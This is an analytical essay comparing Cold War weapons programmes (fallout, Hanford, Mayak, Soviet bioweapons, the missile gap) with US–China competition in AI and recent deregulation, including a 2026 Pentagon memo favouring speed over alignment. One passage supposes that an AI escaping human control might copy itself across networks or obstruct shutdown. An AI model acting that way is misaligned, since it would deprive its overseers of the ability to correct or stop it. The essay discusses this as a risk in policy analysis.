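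After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, most nuclear tests took place underground. This reduced the danger to others and let each side protect its own people from fallout without falling behind in the contest for better weapons. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) reports an estimate by Meyers that the treaty might have saved between 11.7 million and 24.0 million American lives. That figure deserves little weight, because it depends on an assumption about how many tests there would have been without the treaty and on his unusually high estimate of the harm from each. But the treaty clearly reduced the amount of new fallout.

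Underground testing also declined when the Cold War ended. According to AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026), only North Korea has conducted nuclear tests since the 1990s. The timing supports the view that rivalry kept the superpowers testing.

### Hanford and Mayak

Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the first nuclear test and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Its workers extracted it by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine into the air. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting longer before processing the fuel makes the work much safer. During the war, the plant shortened the wait to get plutonium sooner, and it released most of its iodine between 1944 and 1947.

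Radioactive releases then fell because Hanford let the fuel cool for longer and installed filters, even as the rivalry with the Soviet Union grew. A government can therefore improve safety during a race, at least when it has a working plant and the precautions delay production by only weeks.

Rivalry also led Hanford to release radiation deliberately. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the plant processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 or so. The fuel held roughly 600 times as much radioactive iodine as it would have after the normal wait. The aim was to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from their emissions. About 8,000 curies of iodine escaped, compared with fewer than 30 in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania. The public learned of the Hanford release only in 1986.

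The Soviet Union hurried to build a plutonium plant, Mayak, to end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Between 1949 and 1956, the plant discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied drinking water to villages downstream. In September 1957, a waste tank exploded after its cooling failed. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people, most of them months later, and did not admit to the accident until 1989. The US Central Intelligence Agency received reports of the explosion within a few years but also kept them from the public.

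Military urgency explains why Mayak started work before it had safe storage for its waste, but it cannot explain all of the Soviet nuclear safety record. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened at a civilian power station. Soviet specialists had discovered a dangerous flaw in that type of reactor by 1983, but they did not properly explain it to the operators. Secrecy and weak oversight were enough to cause a disaster there without a race against a foreign rival.

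In 1974, the US Congress separated the regulation of civilian nuclear power from its promotion, but nuclear weapons plants continued to regulate themselves. Washington State did not get a binding clean-up agreement for the Hanford weapons plant until 1989, as the Cold War was ending. By then, the site had 177 underground waste tanks, many of which had leaked or were suspected of leaking. Rivalry contributed to the government's weaker outside checks on its own plants than on private power companies, because national security gave officials a reason to keep regulators away.

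Private companies ran Hanford under contract, but the government decided how much plutonium they should make and agreed to cover their losses. Such contracts give a state custody while leaving much of the technical work to firms. They also remove some of a firm's financial reasons for caution, so the state has to provide the oversight that the threat of lawsuits might otherwise have encouraged.

### One side gives up germ weapons

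In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did not wait for a Soviet promise to do the same. His advisers doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research could also help poorer states develop a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. A government that cared only about its own security could therefore see an advantage in stopping.

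In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union soon expanded its secret programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly did civilian research. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were also cheating.

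That belief was wrong, but it may have had the same effect as a real race. Soviet biologists also had other motives. They had fallen behind in genetics after years of political interference, and the promise of new weapons helped some of them win money for the field. The programme grew partly because people believed there was a rivalry, and partly because secrecy protected a large organisation from anyone who could have tested that belief or questioned the spending.

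In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service took away medical records. American and Russian scientists later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible.

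Careless accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk, where a filter was missing, can also happen in peaceful research. In 1978, smallpox apparently escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer who worked in the same building. British health officials quickly traced her contacts, and investigators later published a report on the laboratory's failures. At Sverdlovsk, secrecy made it harder for doctors to recognise the danger and for anyone else to learn from the accident.

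Russia kept its main military biological laboratories closed to foreign experts even after the Cold War, although Yeltsin ordered an end to the biological weapons programme in 1992 and foreign experts visited several of its civilian sites. The American decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969 served the country's interest even though the Soviet Union did not follow, but it did not make the Soviet Union less dangerous or persuade Soviet officials that it was genuine.

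### The missile gap

American leaders made the opposite mistake in the late 1950s, when they wrongly feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Soviet secrecy was only one cause of the error. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the American missiles, produced the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while Army and Navy intelligence thought it was very small.

President Dwight Eisenhower had photographs from spy flights that showed no large Soviet missile deployment, but he did not publish them. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a promise to close the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs then showed that the gap did not exist, yet his administration kept expanding the American missile force. By 1967, the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles in silos.

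The Soviet threat explains why American leaders built some missiles, but not why they built so many after learning how weak the Soviet force was. They were still under political pressure to keep building, because the military services were competing for money and Kennedy would have had to explain to Congress why he was abandoning a promise. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

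### Helping an enemy avoid accidents

Rivalry sometimes gave governments a reason to improve safety. In 1960, members of Congress visited bases in Europe where allied aircraft carried American nuclear bombs and found that a single guard might be all that prevented a pilot from using one. Kennedy ordered coded locks for these weapons in 1962. American officials also described the idea publicly, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained from making its enemy's weapons safer.

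The locks made unauthorised use less likely, but some officers resisted them because they feared a delay in retaliating if an attack was minutes away. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its long-range missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the codes almost useless. The Air Force has disputed his account.

The U.S. Air Force kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The United States stopped these flights in 1968, after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. By then, missiles in silos and submarines could survive an attack, so the country gave up little military strength by ending the flights, which made the restriction easier to accept.

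The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any nuclear accident that might start a war. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for secure storage and safer transport of nuclear weapons in Russia. American and Russian experts exchanged methods for protecting nuclear material between 1994 and 2005.

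A similar exchange with China began in 1994 but ended in 1999, amid American accusations that China had stolen weapons secrets. Some safety methods also reveal how a weapon works, so detailed help might have made the other side's weapons more effective. Officials could still explain why a lock was useful without handing over its design. The most ambitious cooperation came when rivalry had eased, although the locks, the communications link and the accident agreement all date from the Cold War.

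### From bombs to AI

Ord warns against using the atomic bomb as a guide to later technologies. States developed the bomb during a world war, whereas private companies and universities may develop AI alongside governments. A company can sell AI to millions of customers, so giving it up would cost much more than giving up an unreliable germ weapon. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is therefore weak evidence that a government would abandon frontier AI on its own, but better evidence that one might give up a particular military use of AI that has little value.

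Governments could verify some arms treaties more easily than others. They could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from a distance, and none of the original signatories of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty resumed them. They could not easily see inside one another's biological laboratories, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. A secret AI project would resemble the laboratories more than the test sites, though its data centres would need large amounts of electricity and computing hardware, which could help reveal it. Inspectors might find the data centres but be unable to tell what the AI systems inside could do.

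The Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a warning about oversight, though people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually have the original's speed and success in mind. A government that classified its AI safety tests could lose the outside critics who might find a mistake. It could still appoint a separate team with access to the secrets and the authority to stop the work, which the Manhattan Project did not do.

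AI researchers also face a harder question than the physicists did. The physicists could compare the energy the air would gain with the energy it would lose, and the possible reactions in nitrogen were limited. Nobody has an equivalent calculation that can rule out losing control of a highly capable AI. AI developers may also face the question repeatedly, because each new system could behave in ways the previous one did not.

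The worst accidents in the weapons programmes did most of their damage locally. The Mayak explosion contaminated a large region but did not cause a global catastrophe. Most of the people killed by the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk had been within a few kilometres of the laboratory. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which helped to contain the outbreak, but the same Soviet programme also produced smallpox, which does spread that way.

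Fallout spread worldwide, but the dose to most people was small, and governments had time to see the effects and agree to stop the tests that caused it. The bomber flights, too, ended only after crashes had shown what could go wrong. An AI that escaped human control might copy itself across networks or obstruct attempts to shut it down. A state that improved safety only after its first serious accident, as the nuclear powers often did, might then have no chance to correct its mistake.

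## Are governments racing one another in AI?

Governments are racing one another in AI only if rivalry makes them hurry or take fewer precautions. Heavy spending alone is not evidence of a race, because governments can spend on AI for the same reasons they build railways or power stations. The US government openly describes its AI policy as a race with China. The Chinese government does not describe its own policy that way, and researchers disagree about its aims.

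### What Washington says and does

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, and declared in the first line that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. The administration planned to remove rules that slow developers, speed up the building of data centres and power plants, and persuade allies to buy American AI. It also promised research on controlling AI systems and tests of the dangers that frontier models pose to national security, so it saw some safety work as compatible with winning.

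Four months later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order told the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data, so that researchers could train AI models on the data and use AI agents to help run experiments. The mission is meant to speed up science, including research for national security. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had called for a much more ambitious programme, like the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI.

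The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips. The Biden administration began the current export controls in October 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it did so partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Trump kept the controls but made large exceptions. In 2025, he let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which annoyed national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). That December, he approved sales of the more powerful H200.

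A government determined to reach AGI first would have little reason to sell chips like the H200 to its main rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the H200 sales to China as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently. But officials who defended the sales also said they wanted to win, and hoped the sales would earn money for American firms and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Washington has since tightened other controls, including those on distillation (training one AI model on the answers of another). *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that the tighter controls slowed Chinese developers within weeks.

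In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow down. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that on the 13th, the day after Amodei's appeal, he told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". On the 26th, just after he and Xi Jinping agreed to begin talks on AI, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he also ruled out joint work with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

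Three days later, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of a new era. *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an analysis from Vietnam's public broadcaster, VOV, says the order applies to federal communications that have no legal force. The order does not mean anyone has built a superintelligence. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen, China, in November, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology but added that "we have to be very careful" with its bad elements.

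These remarks show that Trump wants to stay ahead. They are weaker evidence that rivalry stops him from slowing down, because he also compared warnings about AI to hoaxes. If he thinks the danger is imaginary, he would have little reason to slow down even without a rival.

American politicians described AI as a race before Trump's second term, and members of both parties still do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from Joe Biden's farewell address and a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China.

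### What Beijing says and does

In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 is mainly about putting the technology to use. The government wants AI in factories, shops, hospitals and public offices. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the plan. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed whole economies over decades.

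The Chinese state has put large sums behind these plans. In 2024, it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In early 2025, it added an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, and the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan of financing over five years. These figures mix shares, loans and promises, so adding them up would give a misleading total. Much of the money goes to chips, robots and factories.

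Private companies pay for most of the race to build larger models, and American companies have far more to spend. Transformer reports that Zhipu, one of China's leading AI laboratories, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. According to Stanford University figures that VOV cites, the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. That count is a poor measure of computing power because data centres vary greatly in size.

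China's chip industry is catching up, but it still has trouble making advanced chips in quantity. *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade* (Wilson, 2026), a partisan article that celebrates the Chinese effort, cites market research that put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips at about a third in the first half of 2026, down from almost all of it in the past. Even Wilson concedes that in early 2025 only about two in five units of one leading Huawei chip worked, compared with an industry standard of three in five.

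The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. If Beijing's main goal were to reach AGI as soon as possible, it would probably let its laboratories buy every chip they could get. The order makes more sense if the government cares more about independence from American suppliers than about speed.

Chinese officials talk about the dangers of AI more readily than Trump does. In April 2025, Xi called for an early-warning and emergency-response system, and official safety guidance issued that September listed loss of control as a risk. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help developing countries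 and later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These offers may reflect real concern, but they would also spread Chinese technology.

China's armed forces want AI too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military hopes to use it to decide faster than an enemy can. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

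### What other countries want

Few other countries expect to build the most capable AI, but most want enough capacity of their own that neither superpower can cut them off. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers that are trying to develop AI outside the rivalry and may get caught in it anyway. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building national AI industries partly to get ahead of each other, according to the Middle East Institute. The European Union and India are paying for shared computing centres so that their own researchers and firms depend less on foreign ones.

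Open models, which anyone can download and run, have regularly closed most of the gap to the frontier within months, according to *The Great AI Game* from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs. A country that mainly wants good public services or competitive industries can therefore wait and use models that others have built.

### Three prizes

Politicians who talk about winning the AI race may mean military advantage, economic growth or control of standards. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whose article Kreps and colleagues cite, count as many as five races between the United States and China. Being first matters much more for some goals than for others.

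The case for hurrying is strongest if AI could give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even AGI might not provide this advantage. A country with very advanced AI might defeat one that had only today's systems, but it might not defeat one whose systems were only slightly less capable. In their illustration, a state at capability level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

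The leader would therefore need a long lead, and its rivals could prevent one. They could steal the finished model, since AI companies cannot yet keep out the most capable state hackers. They could copy part of the model's abilities through distillation, or sabotage the leader's data centres. The leader would also need factories to turn designs into large numbers of weapons.

An obvious reply is that AI might begin to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months would become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen but, like Katzke and Futerman, think such rapid progress would make the AI harder to control. These arguments don't rule out a decisive advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that AI might also improve a leader's defences against theft.

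Ordinary military gains from AI are easier to imagine than a lead that gives one country world domination. An army with better drones, or one that finds targets sooner, could win a battle, but its rival would have time to respond unless that first defeat decided the war.

Being first matters less for economic growth. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares competition for growth to securing oil, in contrast to building nuclear weapons. A factory gains from a useful AI system even if a foreign factory installed one a year earlier. The first developers may earn large profits, but followers can often copy a method for less than it cost to discover. China's plan to spread AI through its economy makes sense for a country that wants economic growth.

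A country controls standards when other countries build on its chips, models and technical rules and then find it expensive to switch. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. An early start helps, but cheap products and willing customers may matter more. China can offer free models to a country that cannot afford American services, even if those models are months behind. Zhang (2026) expects standards and infrastructure to matter more than tariff disputes in bargaining between the United States and China. She cites the American restrictions on Chinese electronics-testing laboratories in April 2026 as an early example.

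Of the benefits governments might race for, only a decisive military advantage would go mainly to whoever was first, and it is also the one whose existence is most doubtful. The AI Action Plan links military and economic benefits, and the power to set standards, to having the largest AI ecosystem. Building the largest ecosystem takes money, customers and electricity, and does not obviously require a government to skip a safety test.

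### How close are they?

By March 2026, the best American model scored only about 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one, according to the Stanford figures in VOV. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described growing pressure on the United States as Chinese models improved. The Hindustan Times column later claimed that the American lead was widening. Both may have been right at the time, since one good release can widen or narrow the gap. Models with similar scores can also differ greatly on the hardest tasks.

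ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from published research, the answers of American models and methods that rivals have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

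If the comparison is right, China cuts the American lead by about half by following so closely. Some of the Chinese speed that alarms Washington is then a by-product of American firms' own speed. If those firms slowed down, China would have less to copy, so the United States might be able to slow down somewhat without losing its lead. The estimate of how China would do if it could not follow is much less certain than the measured gap, because nobody has observed Chinese laboratories working alone.

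### Is China trying to reach AGI first?

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that much of Washington's policy rests on the belief that both countries are racing towards AGI, that the winner will keep its advantage permanently, and that the only sensible response is to speed up at home while denying China chips. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but doubts that it has a single finishing line.

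Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly describes the real race to AGI as one between mostly American companies.

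His side can cite China's actions as well as its documents. A serious state project to build AGI on the American model would require pooling the country's computing power, and Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments spend little on frontier systems, researchers still move between countries, and many leading models are open. States in an all-out race would probably guard their people and discoveries more closely.

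Some of that evidence has weakened. Reuters reported in 2025 that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Two of the three researchers had also written *Against racing to AGI*, so the newer paper is not an independent check on the older one.

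Chinese laboratories' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal. Chinese researchers disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A laboratory that follows his approach may spend more on robots than on giant data centres.

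China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption could also be a consequence of its shortage of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the emphasis to both industry constraints and government policy. A country short of chips may look uninterested in racing even if it isn't, so nobody can tell from present behaviour alone what Chinese leaders would do if they had as many advanced chips as their American rivals.

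China could also have a classified programme that it leaves out of its public plans, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Even if outsiders could see its data centres, the government could secretly direct work inside private companies. The public evidence supports the view that China mainly wants wide adoption of AI and technological independence, but it does not rule out an undisclosed interest in AGI.

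### Who gains from the story of a race?

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how American technology companies have used the fear of China. One of the co-authors drew on the paper for the Transformer article, which gives many examples. In 2017, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on American firms would help their Chinese competitors.

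Military suppliers made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war".

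Opponents of AI regulation have also used the story of a race. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to justify every proposal. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI firms, because it brings them government support at home and perhaps abroad.

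Officials can gain as well. A military service with a frightening rival can ask for a larger budget, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. Several of Trump's advisers on AI had invested in or worked for technology companies, although that does not show their advice was dishonest.

Firms that use the same story want different policies. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling chips there. If the story were only a cover for the industry's interests, firms would have to agree on what those interests were. Critics of the story also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's export controls.

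People who profit from a warning may still believe it, and they may be right. VOA reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November 2026 on the danger of people losing control to superintelligence. The lack of a visible Chinese AGI project is a stronger reason to doubt the firms' claims about China than their interests are, though those interests are a good reason to check the claims.

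### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Suppose American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing. They speed up their own projects and restrict chip exports. Chinese leaders see these steps but do not know they are based on a mistake, so they conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them. They invest heavily in their own chips and tell researchers to keep quiet. American intelligence agencies report the new spending and secrecy, which seem to confirm the original belief.

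Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game to explain why states might avoid a race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone is worth 4, mutual racing is worth 2 and falling behind is worth 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because it is dangerous, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain.

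A state now gains no more by racing alone than it would if both states held back. But if its rival races, racing too is still worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. So a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still do slightly better by racing, if its choice had no effect on the rival. The argument for restraint depends on the claim that a state's choice does affect its rival.

Suppose that racing is certain to make the rival race, while holding back leaves some chance that the rival will hold back too. Racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 3 times that chance, so holding back is better if the chance is more than one in three. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs only rank the outcomes, but a state that wrongly puts the chance near zero will race, and its rival will then race too.

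There are signs that such a cycle has begun. Rhodium Group describes a snowball effect in which American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the AI Action Plan made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report from Russian state media, quotes Chinese experts who saw even the American debate over slowing down as another way to contain their country. The Chinese and Russian governments both have an interest in promoting that view, so it may not be what Chinese leaders privately think.

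China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American export controls. The controls probably made self-reliance more urgent, but China would have wanted its own chips anyway.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that even the narrative of an AI race makes developers less likely to take technical precautions or talk to one another.

### How to tell racing from investing

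Large budgets are poor evidence of a race. It is more revealing when a government gives something up to get ahead.

| What a racing state might do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gather computing power for one AGI project | Pools some of it for science in the Genesis Mission | No concerted effort visible by spring 2026 |
| Give up export income to slow its rival | Restricts chip sales, with large exceptions | Encourages the spread of its open models |
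| Accept slower progress for other goals (a sign against racing) | Sells H200 chips to its rival | Told firms to avoid some Nvidia chips |
| Hide its best work | Firms keep their strongest models closed, often for commercial reasons | Laboratories release many models, but officials discourage some travel |

On this evidence, the United States is competing hard for dominance but does not consistently act as if the first country to reach AGI will win everything. China is competing for independence, adoption and influence, and there is little evidence that its government is racing to AGI.

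Timing would be more informative than any of these signs. If a government shortened its safety tests whenever a rival released a better model, and lengthened them when the rival fell behind, it would be racing. A government that was merely investing would respond mainly to costs and benefits at home. But outsiders can easily get the order of events wrong. After the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks cited it as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, and did so on the day R1 came out, so the model cannot have been the reason.

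If China's chip factories overcome their present difficulties, its use of the extra chips may show more clearly whether it is racing to build AGI. Its plans suggest it would run AI in more hospitals and factories. If the state instead directed most of the chips to a few laboratories to train ever more capable models, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than anything the government has published so far.

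## Has competition led governments to relax safeguards on AI?

Officials who want to loosen rules on AI usually mention foreign competition along with other reasons, such as the cost to business. Some would want fewer rules even if their country had no rival. Rivalry is responsible only for the changes that governments would not have made without it. The evidence for changes caused by rivalry is stronger in military AI than in civilian regulation.

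### Washington and the state laws

Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The promise did not mention China. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and three days later he made global dominance in AI the aim of national policy.

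US states meanwhile began to write their own AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, as the law professor Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That margin overstates the opposition, because some supporters gave up on the ban after a compromise collapsed. Still, fear of China was not enough to get the ban through a Congress that Trump's party controlled.

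Trump tried again to limit state AI laws in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules, but not those that protect children. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the state laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted.

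In the order, Trump wrote that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. He then made three complaints about the state laws:

- Companies, especially start-ups, would struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules.
- Some laws would force developers to build ideological bias into their models. His example was Colorado's ban on discrimination by algorithms.
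- Some states were trying to regulate business outside their borders.

A president with no foreign rival could have made all three complaints. A single national law, even a strict one, would deal with the first and the last.

Some AI companies and investors had reasons to want lighter rules even without foreign competition, because lighter rules would reduce their compliance costs. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new political group with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI regulation.

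Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it rests on three false assumptions. The first is that deregulation can produce a lasting lead, but he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow developers down a great deal, but he cites a review of research that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. The third is that the extra speed makes a country safer. He expects the opposite, because weaker rules would help hackers and people who want to make biological weapons, and would encourage governments to deploy AGI before they could control it. If every country deregulates to keep up, none gains much of a lead and all face more danger.

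Abiri's case against the first assumption is weaker if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Environmental rules may also be a poor guide to the burden of safety tests that delay a new model. But he only needs to show that the speed gained by removing regulation is worth less than the protection lost.

Like other critics of the AI race narrative, Abiri thinks it persists because it is useful to companies and politicians. If he is right, an agreement with China might not lead governments to restore the rules.

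### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or helps run a power grid. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that a new law postponed them until December 2027. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, the law postponed them by 12 months, to August 2028.

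The European Commission's main reasons were that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and that some member states had not yet appointed regulators. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for business.

Competition was also part of the argument. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to help Europe compete. That September, Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on the EU's weak economic growth, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The American government had also been pressing the EU to relax its technology rules.

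The missing standards would have caused trouble even if Europe had led the world in AI. Economic competition probably made a delay more attractive than alternatives such as temporary guidance, but there is little sign that fear of a military rival influenced the decision. From December 2026, the new law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

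More importantly, the delay does not cover the AI Act's separate rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Those developers must still test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The delay may leave a rejected job applicant with less protection, but it does little to change the danger of a catastrophe from frontier AI.

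### "Speed wins"

In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted a new AI strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He told officials to expect a race in military AI for the foreseeable future and to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers and users intend. Hegseth did not estimate either risk or name a rival country.

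He gave several instructions to speed things up:

- Staff should have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A supplier's ability to deliver on that schedule would be a main criterion in buying AI.
- Officials should remove "blockers", which in his list include testing and certification as well as slow hiring and contracting.
- A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that was not in a statute. The department's policy on autonomous weapons is a directive rather than a statute, so the board may have the power to waive parts of it.
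- Officials should weigh risks as if the country were at war.

The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy later adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy. The department's main AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. This growth is evidence of fast adoption, but it doesn't measure how many tests officials shortened or skipped.

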